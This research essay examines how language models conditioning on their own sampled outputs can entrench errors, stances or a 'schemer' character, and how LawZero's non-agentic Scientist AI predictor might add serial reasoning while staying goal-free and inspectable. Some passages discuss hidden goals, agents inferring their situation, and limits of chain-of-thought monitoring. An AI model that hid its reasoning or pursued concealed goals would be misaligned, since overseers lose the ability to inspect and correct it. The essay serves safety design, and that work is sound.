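# Adding serial computation to a non-agentic predictor without feeding it its own sampled outputs

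## Non-agentic predictors, and why a language model reads its own output

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system that takes a question, returns a probability for an answer, and does nothing else. Scientists could use one to estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true. A company could use one to estimate how likely each action proposed by an AI agent is to cause harm, and block the actions that score too high. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit, are trying to build such a predictor, using a design they call Scientist AI.

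Answering hard questions takes many steps of reasoning, each building on the last. The language models behind today's chatbots carry out those steps by writing text and reading it back as input. This works very well for chatbots, but a predictor should report what the evidence supports, and if it reasons this way, its answer depends partly on what it happened to write earlier. Whether it can reason in many steps without reading its own output depends on how these networks compute.

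### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often shorter than a word. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives the example of "dreaming", which becomes "dream" and "ing". The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them, according to Aboulalaâ's *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

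The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a kind of network called a transformer. In each layer of a transformer, a part called attention lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it, and a second part transforms each position on its own. A modern transformer has dozens of these layers, and one run of an input through all of them is called a forward pass. The designers fix the number of layers when they build the network, so a question about the capital of France goes through as many layers as a question about an unproved theorem. The vectors that carry intermediate results between layers make up the network's latent state, which is not text and which people cannot simply read.

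By the top of the stack the network has compressed everything so far into one vector, typically of a thousand to ten thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results gives that token a score, z. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token v) = exp(z_v) / (the sum of exp(z_u) over every token u in the vocabulary)

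If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The forward pass ends when it has produced a probability for every possible next token. Choosing a token is a separate step, and Aboulalaâ complains that most accounts don't mention it. The software around the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the input. The network then runs again on the longer input, and the process repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end.

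After the first draw, the model computes each new output from an input that includes its own earlier sampled outputs, which is called self-conditioning. Randomness makes this more troubling but is not the only problem. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token. This removes the randomness, but the model's own output still goes back into its input as though it were part of the prompt.

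Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the text in a large corpus. That objective doesn't refer to the world the text describes, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical, whether or not it is true.

### Where the extra steps come from

A computation is a serial step if it cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Extra people can speed up a vote count by splitting up the ballot boxes, but they can't speed up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. Transformers are very good at parallel work, since each layer processes every position in the text at once, but their number of layers limits how much serial work they can do.

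Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain the limit by the directions in which information can travel. Within the network, it moves up from one layer to the next and right from earlier positions in the text to later ones, but never down. Suppose layer 30 of a 40-layer network computes an intermediate result, and the next step of the reasoning needs something that only layer 10 can do. Layer 10 has already run at that position, and at later positions only the layers above 30 can read the result, so moving along the text doesn't help.

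Writing the result down does help, because the written token enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass, where layer 10 can use it. Chain of thought does this on a large scale. The model writes intermediate reasoning as text and takes it back as input, and each token it writes allows another pass through all the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole process as one long circuit made of copies of the same network, with each copy's outputs wired to the inputs of later copies. If the 40-layer network writes 500 tokens before it answers, the longest path through that circuit crosses roughly 20,000 layers, compared with 40 if it writes nothing first.

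The channel that makes this possible is very narrow. A token chosen from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the vector it came from holds thousands of numbers. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.34 enters the bottom layer exactly as it would if the model had given it 0.99. As a result, a token sampled by chance early on can commit the model to a position that the rest of its reasoning then supports.

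However, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including Bengio, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model has to think out loud on hard enough tasks. They see this as an opportunity for safety because people can read what it writes. Anyone who moves the extra steps from the text into the latent state loses some of this safety benefit and has to get it back in another way.

### A predictor with a definite target

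A transformer does not have to generate text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of what these networks can compute, describes how the same network can output a single probability instead of a new token. The Scientist AI predictor also outputs a single probability. The remaining question is what this should be the probability of.

A query to the predictor is a pair (x, y), where x is some context and y is a statement that is either true or false. Let x be "the grass is wet" and y be "it is raining". The predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of how probable rain is, given wet grass. As Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set it up, this number has an exact target. Take a prior belief, P_0, and update it on a fixed dataset, D_n, of n observations. The result is a Bayesian posterior, P_n, and training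 pushes Q towards it:

Q(y | x) ≈ P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the design, explains the posterior in terms of theories about the world. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that theory. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory. If each extra bit halves the prior and two theories fit the data equally well, the one that takes ten more bits to state gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

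The answer to a query is the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose the leading theory has a weight of 0.7 and makes rain 90% likely, while its only rival has a weight of 0.3 and makes it 20% likely. The answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69, whereas a system that used only the leading theory would answer 0.9. The difference matters a lot when y is "this action will kill someone" and only the lower-weight theory predicts it.

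Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are too many theories and too many circumstances that the query leaves out, such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers. A neural network has to approximate it. Even a perfect approximation could be wrong about the world if the data were sparse or the prior were bad. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest only in the sense that its answer depends on the prior, the data and the limits of the computation, and not on any preference about the answer's effects.

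Another problem is that most of the data consists of things people wrote. Unlike ordinary language models, the predictor would train on text tagged by type. Bengio explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that nearly all text would be tagged as a "communication act", a record that somebody said something. A much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, would be tagged as facts. If a million web pages contain the claim that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns that the claim appears on those pages. It treats whether the Earth is flat as a separate variable, whose probability it has to infer from everything else.

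A statement of that second sort, unobserved but able to account for the evidence if true, is called a latent explanation. It is a sentence that anyone can read and dispute. The word "latent" has a different meaning in "latent state", which refers to numbers inside a network.

The design has two parts, whose names and roles changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, a world model proposed theories and weighted them by the posterior, and an inference machine used the weighted theories to answer queries. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's 2026 non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, instead describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator that assigns the probabilities. (The 2026 technical paper calls the proposing part the Explainer.) The 2025 world model had to get the weights right, but the generator is allowed to produce even misleading or self-serving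 arguments, because the estimator judges them and only the estimator has to be neutral. The design is still in progress. For example, the 2026 technical paper lists what the tagging of the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

### Why not just let it think out loud?

The argument that such a system is non-agentic relies on an account of agency with three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. A chess engine favours winning. A classifier that learns only to fit its observations has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers count errors on one class double. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues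 argued in 2025 that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them. They would therefore keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to reporting a probability, and prevent goals from forming, in part through training that never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

Chain of thought tends to strengthen both of the pillars that the design tries to weaken. A predictor that returns only a number with one correct value has very little room for choice, but one that first writes 500 tokens makes 500 choices, each of which affects the number. The 2025 paper also holds that a goal requires some persistent state to keep track of it, and the model's own accumulating text is such a state, if only until the query ends. The content of that text matters too. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text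 is not goal-directed as a predictor, but they add in a footnote that *sampling* from it often produces agentic behaviour, because it imitates humans and humans are agents. On this view, a network can be harmless when someone only reads its probabilities, but less so when someone samples from them and feeds the result back in.

The Scientist AI rules forbid memory *between* queries, but they don't necessarily forbid chain of thought. Each query gets a fresh instance, and two identical queries should get the same answer. The 2025 paper warns that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next query is how one would turn it into an agent. Recurrence within a query is allowed if it starts afresh each time. However, a single randomly sampled chain of thought may lead to different answers to identical queries, and it introduces the same kind of feedback within a query.

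The other option is to answer in one forward pass, but Bengio and colleagues don't think that is good enough for their own design. They compare such an answer to what Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast and intuitive mode of human thought, and concede that it can be incoherent, biased and easy to manipulate. They want to add slower deliberation when a query arrives, and one of their models for it is the chain of thought of recent language models. One pass may be too shallow for the questions that matter most, yet the usual way of adding depth makes the predictor condition on its own samples. Adding more layers would only postpone the problem, since their number would still be fixed in advance and every easy question would have to go through all of them.

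Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design can use transformers or whatever else works best, so the serial steps don't have to come from written text. A looped transformer sends its latent state through the same block of layers several times before it gives any output. Iterative refinement starts from a rough answer, or a rough latent state, and applies the same correction repeatedly until the result stops changing. A diffusion model starts from noise or blanked-out text and cleans it up over a series of rounds, up to 48 in the version of DiffusionGemma that *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) analyses. The Scientist AI proposal itself is to sample several sets of latent explanations, have the predictor judge how probable each statement is, and average the resulting answers.

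## How conditioning on its own samples changes a model's answers

Suppose a language model has read the start of a text, and its predictions give a weight of 0.90 to an honest author and 0.10 to a schemer, who writes to mislead. The model's "belief" in the schemer is just that 0.10 weight. A certain phrase has a probability of 0.05 if the honest author is writing and 0.50 if the schemer is.

The model produces the phrase with probability 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.095. If the software happens to draw it, the phrase becomes part of the input, and Bayes' rule gives

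P(schemer | phrase) = (0.10 × 0.50) / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

The belief has risen fivefold, though the model has learned nothing about the world, since a random number generator picked the phrase. The rise also increases the chance of a second such phrase from 0.095 to 0.29, and if the model samples one, the belief reaches 0.92.

In most runs the phrase doesn't come up, and the model's belief that the schemer is the author falls to about 0.055. The average over all possible samples is still exactly 0.10, so the error comes from following a single sample. If the text goes on long enough, the model becomes nearly certain of one author in each run, and in about one run in ten it settles on the schemer. Its answer then reflects only that author's views, when it should have mixed the two authors' views in a ratio of nine to one. Averaging the answers of many runs would restore the mixture, which is one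 reason to sample several explanations.

Statisticians call this constancy of the average the martingale property. It implies that a belief that starts at p reaches c or higher in at most p/c of runs. Starting from 0.10, at most a fifth of runs ever reach 0.5, and starting from 0.001, at most one in 500 do. For an ideal model, then, self-conditioning cannot make a rare author common across runs. It only determines which runs get the rare author. Even with a starting belief of 0.001, though, a predictor that answers a million queries could have 2,000 bad runs.

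Real models don't have this guarantee. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether the martingale property holds when language models learn from examples in their input, and found violations in three experiments.

A single sampled answer can determine a model's later answers. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model had to "secretly choose" one of ten numbered options. Every run had the same transcript at that point, and therefore the same internal state, yet the model's later answers were spread over all ten options, so it had not yet chosen one. Once the model had named an option, its later preference followed that option in about 99% of branches. Someone who saw only one branch might well conclude that the model had chosen at the start.

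### Why a model's own text is bad evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal account of what goes wrong. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

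When the model chooses instead of the expert, it picks a box at random but treats the choice as though the expert had made it. It therefore predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It happens because the prize's location, a hidden variable, influenced the expert's choices but cannot influence the model's.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, do(a) means that something outside the usual causes set the action to a, so the action says nothing about those causes. With θ for the hidden variable, the two ways of updating are

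P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

Under the second rule, the model in the box game keeps giving each location a probability of one half. In the two-author example, the probability assigned to the schemer stays at 0.10 after the phrase. The model can still learn from what happens next, such as the frog jumping out, because the results of an action do carry information about the world.

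A slot machine with five arms shows how strong the effect can be. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model, imitating the expert, pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The failure should reduce the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But a model that mistakes its own pull for the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best. The odds therefore double after a failure. In the runs published by Ortega and colleagues, two of the three models that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm, while all three that treated their pulls as interventions found the best one. Three runs of each are weak evidence, but the calculation above explains the results.

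The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose a user writes the first and third words of a sequence and the model writes the second. When the model writes the fourth word, it should take all three into account, but it should not treat its own word as evidence of what the user knows or intends. An ordinary language model cannot make this distinction because every token enters its input in the same way.

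Teaching a model the distinction is hard. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model sample its own action during training while an expert, who can see the hidden variable, reveals what the expert would have done. The model is then scored on the probability it gave to the expert's action. This requires an expert who is available during training to respond to whatever the model does. Most language models start from a fixed dataset, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning the distinction from one as an open problem. They say the problem can be ignored if the outside observations already reveal the hidden variable, because the model's own words then add almost nothing, or if there is no hidden variable, because then there is no delusion.

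In chain of thought, unlike in the box game, the same tokens carry both useful results and misleading evidence. When a model writes "17 × 24 = 408", its next steps should rely on 408, because that number was computed from the question and the network may not be able to repeat the computation in one pass. A model with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from its own text and could safely disregard it as evidence, but a real transformer that did so would lose the serial computation that the text provides.

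### Four faults with different cures

Self-conditioning covers at least four faults, and a design can fix one while leaving the others in place.

*Commitment to one path* is the fault in the two-author example. It affects even a perfect model, but averaging over enough independent runs removes it.

*Compounding errors* come from the model's imperfections. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest case, in which every step succeeds with the same probability p and the model never corrects itself, so the chance of t correct steps in a row is p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to about 50% after 69 steps and 37% after 100. Averaging over runs helps if their errors are scattered, but not if most runs go wrong in the same direction.

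The fault in the box game is *taking "I said z" for "z is true"*. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the model's input, and the model may then treat it as a fact. Averaging over runs doesn't fix this, because every run of the box game predicts the prize with certainty. The Scientist AI's communication-act tags should help by keeping the guess from counting as a fact. But a record that someone used the schemer's phrase is still evidence about who is speaking, so the tag would also have to identify the model as the speaker.

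*Training that rewards useful samples* teaches the network to write text for its effects if it scores the final answer and makes whatever reasoning came before a good score more likely. Developers building an agent might want this, because Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on its own actions, conditioned on success, eliminates self-delusions, and that the resulting agents converge on optimal policies in the limit. But this cure for the third fault turns a non-agentic predictor into an agent, which the design is meant to avoid.

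### Experiments on errors

In the clearest experiment on self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task was simple and required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the main group, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

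Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the formula p^t doesn't predict. One possible reason was that the input had grown longer. To separate this from self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

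Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors injected into the history rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) became less accurate when the history contained errors. With a clean history, they were almost perfect at turn 100, so they had largely overcome the problem of length. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

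"Thinking" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards succeeding at the task. The stability may also come from the software deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The model's reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers.

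Deleting old text and training for success could each explain the result, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Deleting old text is compatible with the design of a non-agentic predictor, but training for success may not be. The experiment also tests only whether errors carry over between turns. Within a turn, a thinking model still reads thousands of its own sampled tokens.

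Other fixes were less effective. Asking models without this training to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to check their previous total helped some of them early on, but the checks filled up the input and performance collapsed more sharply later. Keeping only the most recent turns worked well, though mainly because keeping a running total requires only the last turn. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they admit this judgement is subjective.

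Harder problems give a similar result. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 8 tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems both with no drafts and after seeing one or two incorrect drafts, which it was told to verify first. The drafts typically cut performance by 10–20%. The percentages of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each, were as follows:

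| Model | Clean start | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

The drop was small for the strongest models, and models have improved a great deal since. Cheng and colleagues also chose problems that some models sometimes got wrong, so we can't infer much about easy questions from the size of the drop.

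A designer can't rely on error detection alone, because performance still dropped on most tasks when the prompt said the draft was wrong. In a puzzle where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions exactly, and they found that new attempts resembled the wrong draft more than attempts made without a draft did. Some models recovered after they judged the draft wrong themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. Training it to start over after finding an error raised its score on one set of problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, with smaller gains elsewhere, but made it worse at using correct drafts.

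Most of these drafts came from a small group of other models, so the main experiment concerns errors in the input, whatever their source. A second experiment did feed a model its own output. GPT-OSS-20B wrote an answer, then repeatedly read and revised it. This added serial steps, but the model's accuracy fell from one round to the next. When the same model instead produced independent answers and took a majority vote, its accuracy rose steadily.

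The problem also appears in ordinary conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed or shortened the model's past replies in real multi-turn chats. According to a judge model, replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. In one chat, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new code when it could see its old reply, but wrote correct code when it couldn't.

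### Experiments on beliefs and stances

A predictor could make no arithmetic errors and still drift towards whatever it said first. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for this drift by asking whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which it will move. A judge model reads the reasoning and rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly it favours a statement at each point. He and colleagues then fit the line

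change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

For an ideal reasoner, M is zero, because any predictable change should already be part of the current belief. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise further, relative to low ones. M was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups, which covered six models, three kinds of question and three prompts. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on questions of opinion. When M is 0.1, a model that starts half a point higher on the scale moves 0.05 further upwards in one reasoning step. Asking the models to think critically barely changed the average. On forecasting questions, setups with a larger M also made less accurate predictions.

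*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by contrast, finds no entrenchment in models that choose biochemical experiments. It corrects a bias in the original estimate of M caused by noise in the measured starting belief. This bias is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because it lowers M, and He and colleagues still found M to be positive. The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. The models choosing experiments received new data after their choices, and the first update replaced most of their earlier beliefs. That fits the account by Ortega and colleagues, in which informative observations outweigh the model's own words. A predictor that reasons for 500 tokens about a fixed question gets no new data.

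Models also changed their answers less often when they could see the answer they had given earlier, according to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025). Further experiments suggested that this wasn't simple copying.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, November 2026) measures how an answer to one question affects the answer to another in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, and formed 3,600 ordered pairs. For each pair, Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and compared the second answers. The two inputs differed in only that token, so it caused the whole difference. On average, it changed the probability of "Yes" by between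 0.06 and 0.22 in 21 of the models and by 0.71 in the other, a very small model.

The direction of the change is harder to interpret. In many models, a "Yes" made another "Yes" less likely more often than it made it more likely, the opposite of what one would expect. Some of these reversals make sense, since a person who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But logic cannot explain all of them, because the direction also depended on the prompt. In one model, a "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt asked it to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. The survey prompt also complicates the interpretation, because a real respondent's first answer is evidence about the second.

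Armstrong traced the effect to a single direction in each model's latent state, shared across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, so it might work as a repair. But in two models, even the mildest version of the removal also reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked on their own.

### From errors to character

Unlike the two-author example, which is about character, most of the experiments are about mistakes. Sinha, Cheng, Huang and their colleagues show that errors in the input lead to more errors, and Armstrong and He show effects on opinions and judgements. None of the experiments shows a model sampling a deceptive phrase by chance and then scheming.

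*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, May 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. It tests whether models react differently to text they wrote themselves by measuring entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and grows as its predictions spread out. In post-trained models, which have been turned from text predictors into chat assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. When five such models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, each was most confident when reading its own answers.

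The advantage was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. It also depended on the character the model was playing. Asvin G. and Lindsey told one model to write as a pirate, a scientist and other characters, and then had it read the results in each role. The model was more confident when it read text in the same role it had written it in, and most confident when that role was the default assistant. Text in a given character therefore makes the same model surer of how to continue in that character, roughly as we would expect from the two-author example. But being confident about the next token is not the same as having a goal, and the study does not test whether a harmful character would become established in the same way.

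The step from errors to character is therefore an inference. The mechanism supports it because it doesn't depend on what the hidden variable is. A record full of wrong sums suggests a careless author in the same way that a manipulative phrase suggests a schemer, and Sinha and colleagues describe their models as drifting towards "a personality that makes errors". But post-training may make the assistant's character so dominant that chance phrases hardly matter. If the schemer's initial probability is 0.001 instead of 0.10, one phrase raises it only to about 0.01, and it takes three to reach 0.5.

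Sinha, Cheng and Armstrong all inserted text that the model had not written, at least in their main experiments. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models become less confident when someone else writes the start of their answer, on a topic they would not have chosen. Inserted errors may therefore affect a model less than its own errors do, or differently.

In the same study, the original text predictors, before post-training, showed almost no extra confidence on their own writing, so a system trained only to predict might avoid this form of self-recognition. In a model whose training stages Asvin G. and Lindsey could examine separately, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so reinforcement learning was not needed to produce it. Some of the commitment also came before any sampling. When asked to think of a food and explain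 why it was interesting, post-trained models returned to the same few foods far more often than the original predictors did. They had settled on a topic before writing the first token, so keeping them from reading their own output would not undo that choice.

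## What a replacement must preserve, and how to test for it

A specification for the replacement should start from the reasons for expecting the predictor to have no goals, and rule out whatever would undermine them. "No self-conditioning" is a poor specification because a predictor that never reads its own text could still carry a hidden preference from one step of reasoning to the next. It also forbids harmless steps, such as writing down 17 × 24 = 408 and using the 408 later.

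Those reasons are spread across the Scientist AI papers. Five concern the predictor's reasoning process: it keeps no memory between queries, each query has one correct answer, it evaluates intermediate statements for truth, its training ignores the effects of its answers, and people can inspect its reasoning. All five come from the papers, but the selection and most of the tests that follow do not.

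### Why goals need a choice and a memory

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues started from decision theory, which treats an agent as something that makes choices. Having a goal is itself an arbitrary choice between that goal and its opposite. For example, nothing in the rules of chess makes winning better than losing. They infer that a system with a goal needs a persistent state to keep track of what it chose. If the system forgot its choice, it couldn't work it out again from its data, as it could with a fact like the boiling point of water.

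Pursuing a goal takes many choices. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses Go as an example. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Picking out a winning line therefore takes about 660 bits of choice, and Bengio proposes a count of this kind as a measure of agency. A predictor that returns one number with one correct value has few bits available for anything else. Its answers to many queries could still form a plan, but only if they fit together, which is harder without a record of the earlier answers.

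The argument about memory is incomplete because a network's weights also persist. If training stored a goal in them, every fresh instance would have it, even if the memory were cleared between queries. The design therefore also needs conditions on training. Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in the question. They would leave any mention of the AI out of the query or, if that isn't possible, stipulate that the AI is cut off from the world.

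### The five requirements

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim as an AI that is "memoryless and state-less". The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines this precisely: the predictor's output depends only on the current query, and the predictor has no writable memory that outlasts a query. This definition allows recurrence within a query and allows the query itself to contain history. When the predictor serves as a guardrail, its context may include past queries, but that history is explicit in the input, and the same query with the same history must get the same answer.

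The unique-answer requirement concerns the training objective, J, which measures how far a predictor Q is from the posterior:

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than P_n

If two answers scored equally well, a system could pick the one whose effects it preferred. A trained network only approximates the posterior, so some room for this choice remains in practice. The question also has no single answer in two situations.

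A contradictory query conditions on a premise x that is impossible. The probability of y given x is P(x and y) / P(x), which is then 0/0, so any number fits. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a guardrail reject queries whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

The other is a prediction that affects what it predicts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would be correct once announced, because it would scare them off. Answers of 0.9 and 0.8 would also make themselves correct, though 0.8 is unstable. The question doesn't determine which of these numbers the system should report, yet the choice changes the company's chance of success.

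The 2026 design keeps this decision out of the predictor. The predictor only estimates what would happen *if* the system announced a given number, and each such question has one answer. The code around the predictor, called the Scaffold, then chooses among the self-consistent numbers by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits the least about the future. Heitzig would remove the choice by reporting a range set by a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the startup would have a 0.3 chance if the system said nothing, and a higher forecast always raises that chance. The range then runs from 0.1, the value that repeated forecasting would reach, to 0.3, the chance under silence.

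A replacement must estimate the probability that a statement is true, which differs from the probability that someone will write it. Suppose there are ten equally natural ways to write that a bridge is unsafe. A language model that represents the danger as certain might give each wording a probability of 0.1, though the statement should get a probability near 1. We can also multiply probabilities of truth along an argument. If the first step is 90% likely to be true, and the second is 80% likely given the first, the probability that both are true is 0.72.

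The requirement also affects how a design should handle its own intermediate results. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* counts the output of executed code as a fact in the tagged data. By that rule, 408 is a fact if a calculator returned it. If the model sampled 408, it is only something the model said, and the predictor still has to judge whether it is right.

No part of training, including the objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep, may depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying the predictor's answers. Extra reasoning steps put this at risk because they have to be trained, and an obvious way to train them is to reward whichever steps led to a good outcome. For a component that learns to select tools, Bengio and colleagues would define success as a better score on J, never as an effect in the world. The same rule would suit a component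 that learns to select reasoning steps.

Predictors can be more or less open to inspection. Fornasiere and colleagues want predictions to pass through a bottleneck of readable causal claims, so that a goal would be harder to hide. But a neural network still assigns the probability of each claim. The 2025 paper compares this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by intuition. A user could ask for more and more detailed reasons, though the 2026 paper concedes that these might never reveal beliefs the network cannot put into words. Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of serial steps between points that a person can read, is a rough measure of how much hidden computation is possible.

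### What goes back in, and how the system uses it

None of these requirements determines which intermediate results a predictor may reuse within a query. Two distinctions, neither from the Scientist AI papers, help decide this.

Three kinds of intermediate result can be fed back into the predictor. *Sampled text* is words that the software drew at random. A *sampled hypothesis* is also drawn at random, but it is a statement that is true or false, such as "the sprinklers were on". A *deterministic latent state* is a set of vectors that the network computed from the question without any random draw, so the same question always produces the same state.

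The other distinction is between treating an earlier result as evidence about the answer and treating it as a working position that a rule corrects towards a fixed target. An example of the second use is finding the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing a guess g with the average of g and 2/g. Starting from 1, the guesses run 1.5, 1.417, 1.414. Starting from 5, they run 2.7, 1.72, 1.44, 1.414. Every guess goes back into the calculation, but a bad start only adds a few steps. An example of the first use is someone who estimates an average height from four measurements with a mean of 170 cm, and counts their own first guess of 190 cm as a fifth measurement. They get 174 cm, and further thought won't remove the error while the guess counts as data.

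| What goes back in | Used as evidence | Used as a working position |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | A model reads its own manipulative phrase and infers a manipulative author | A model blanks out and rewrites the parts of a draft that fit the question badly |
| Sampled hypothesis | A predictor assumes the sprinklers were on and answers accordingly | A rule keeps or replaces "the sprinklers were on", depending on how probable it is |
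| Deterministic latent state | A network counts its early leaning as a further reason for the same answer | A network applies the same correction until the state stops changing |

A system can legitimately use a hypothesis as evidence if it also considers the alternatives. Suppose the sprinklers were on with probability 0.4, and the probability of rain is 0.2 if they were on and 0.9 if they were off. The correct probability of rain is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62. A system that samples one hypothesis and stops will answer 0.2 or 0.9, but the average of its answers over many samples approaches 0.62.

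A working position can also be unsafe. If the square-root rule starts from −1, it settles on −1.414, because 2 has two square roots. The starting point then determines the answer, much as the founder's oracle had to choose between 0.1 and 0.9. Removing randomness doesn't help, since a fixed starting point gives the same arbitrary answer every time. The correction rule must have only one value it can settle on, and that value must be the posterior.

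### Tests and what failure looks like

| Requirement | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between queries | Repeat a query after fifty unrelated ones | The answer shifts |
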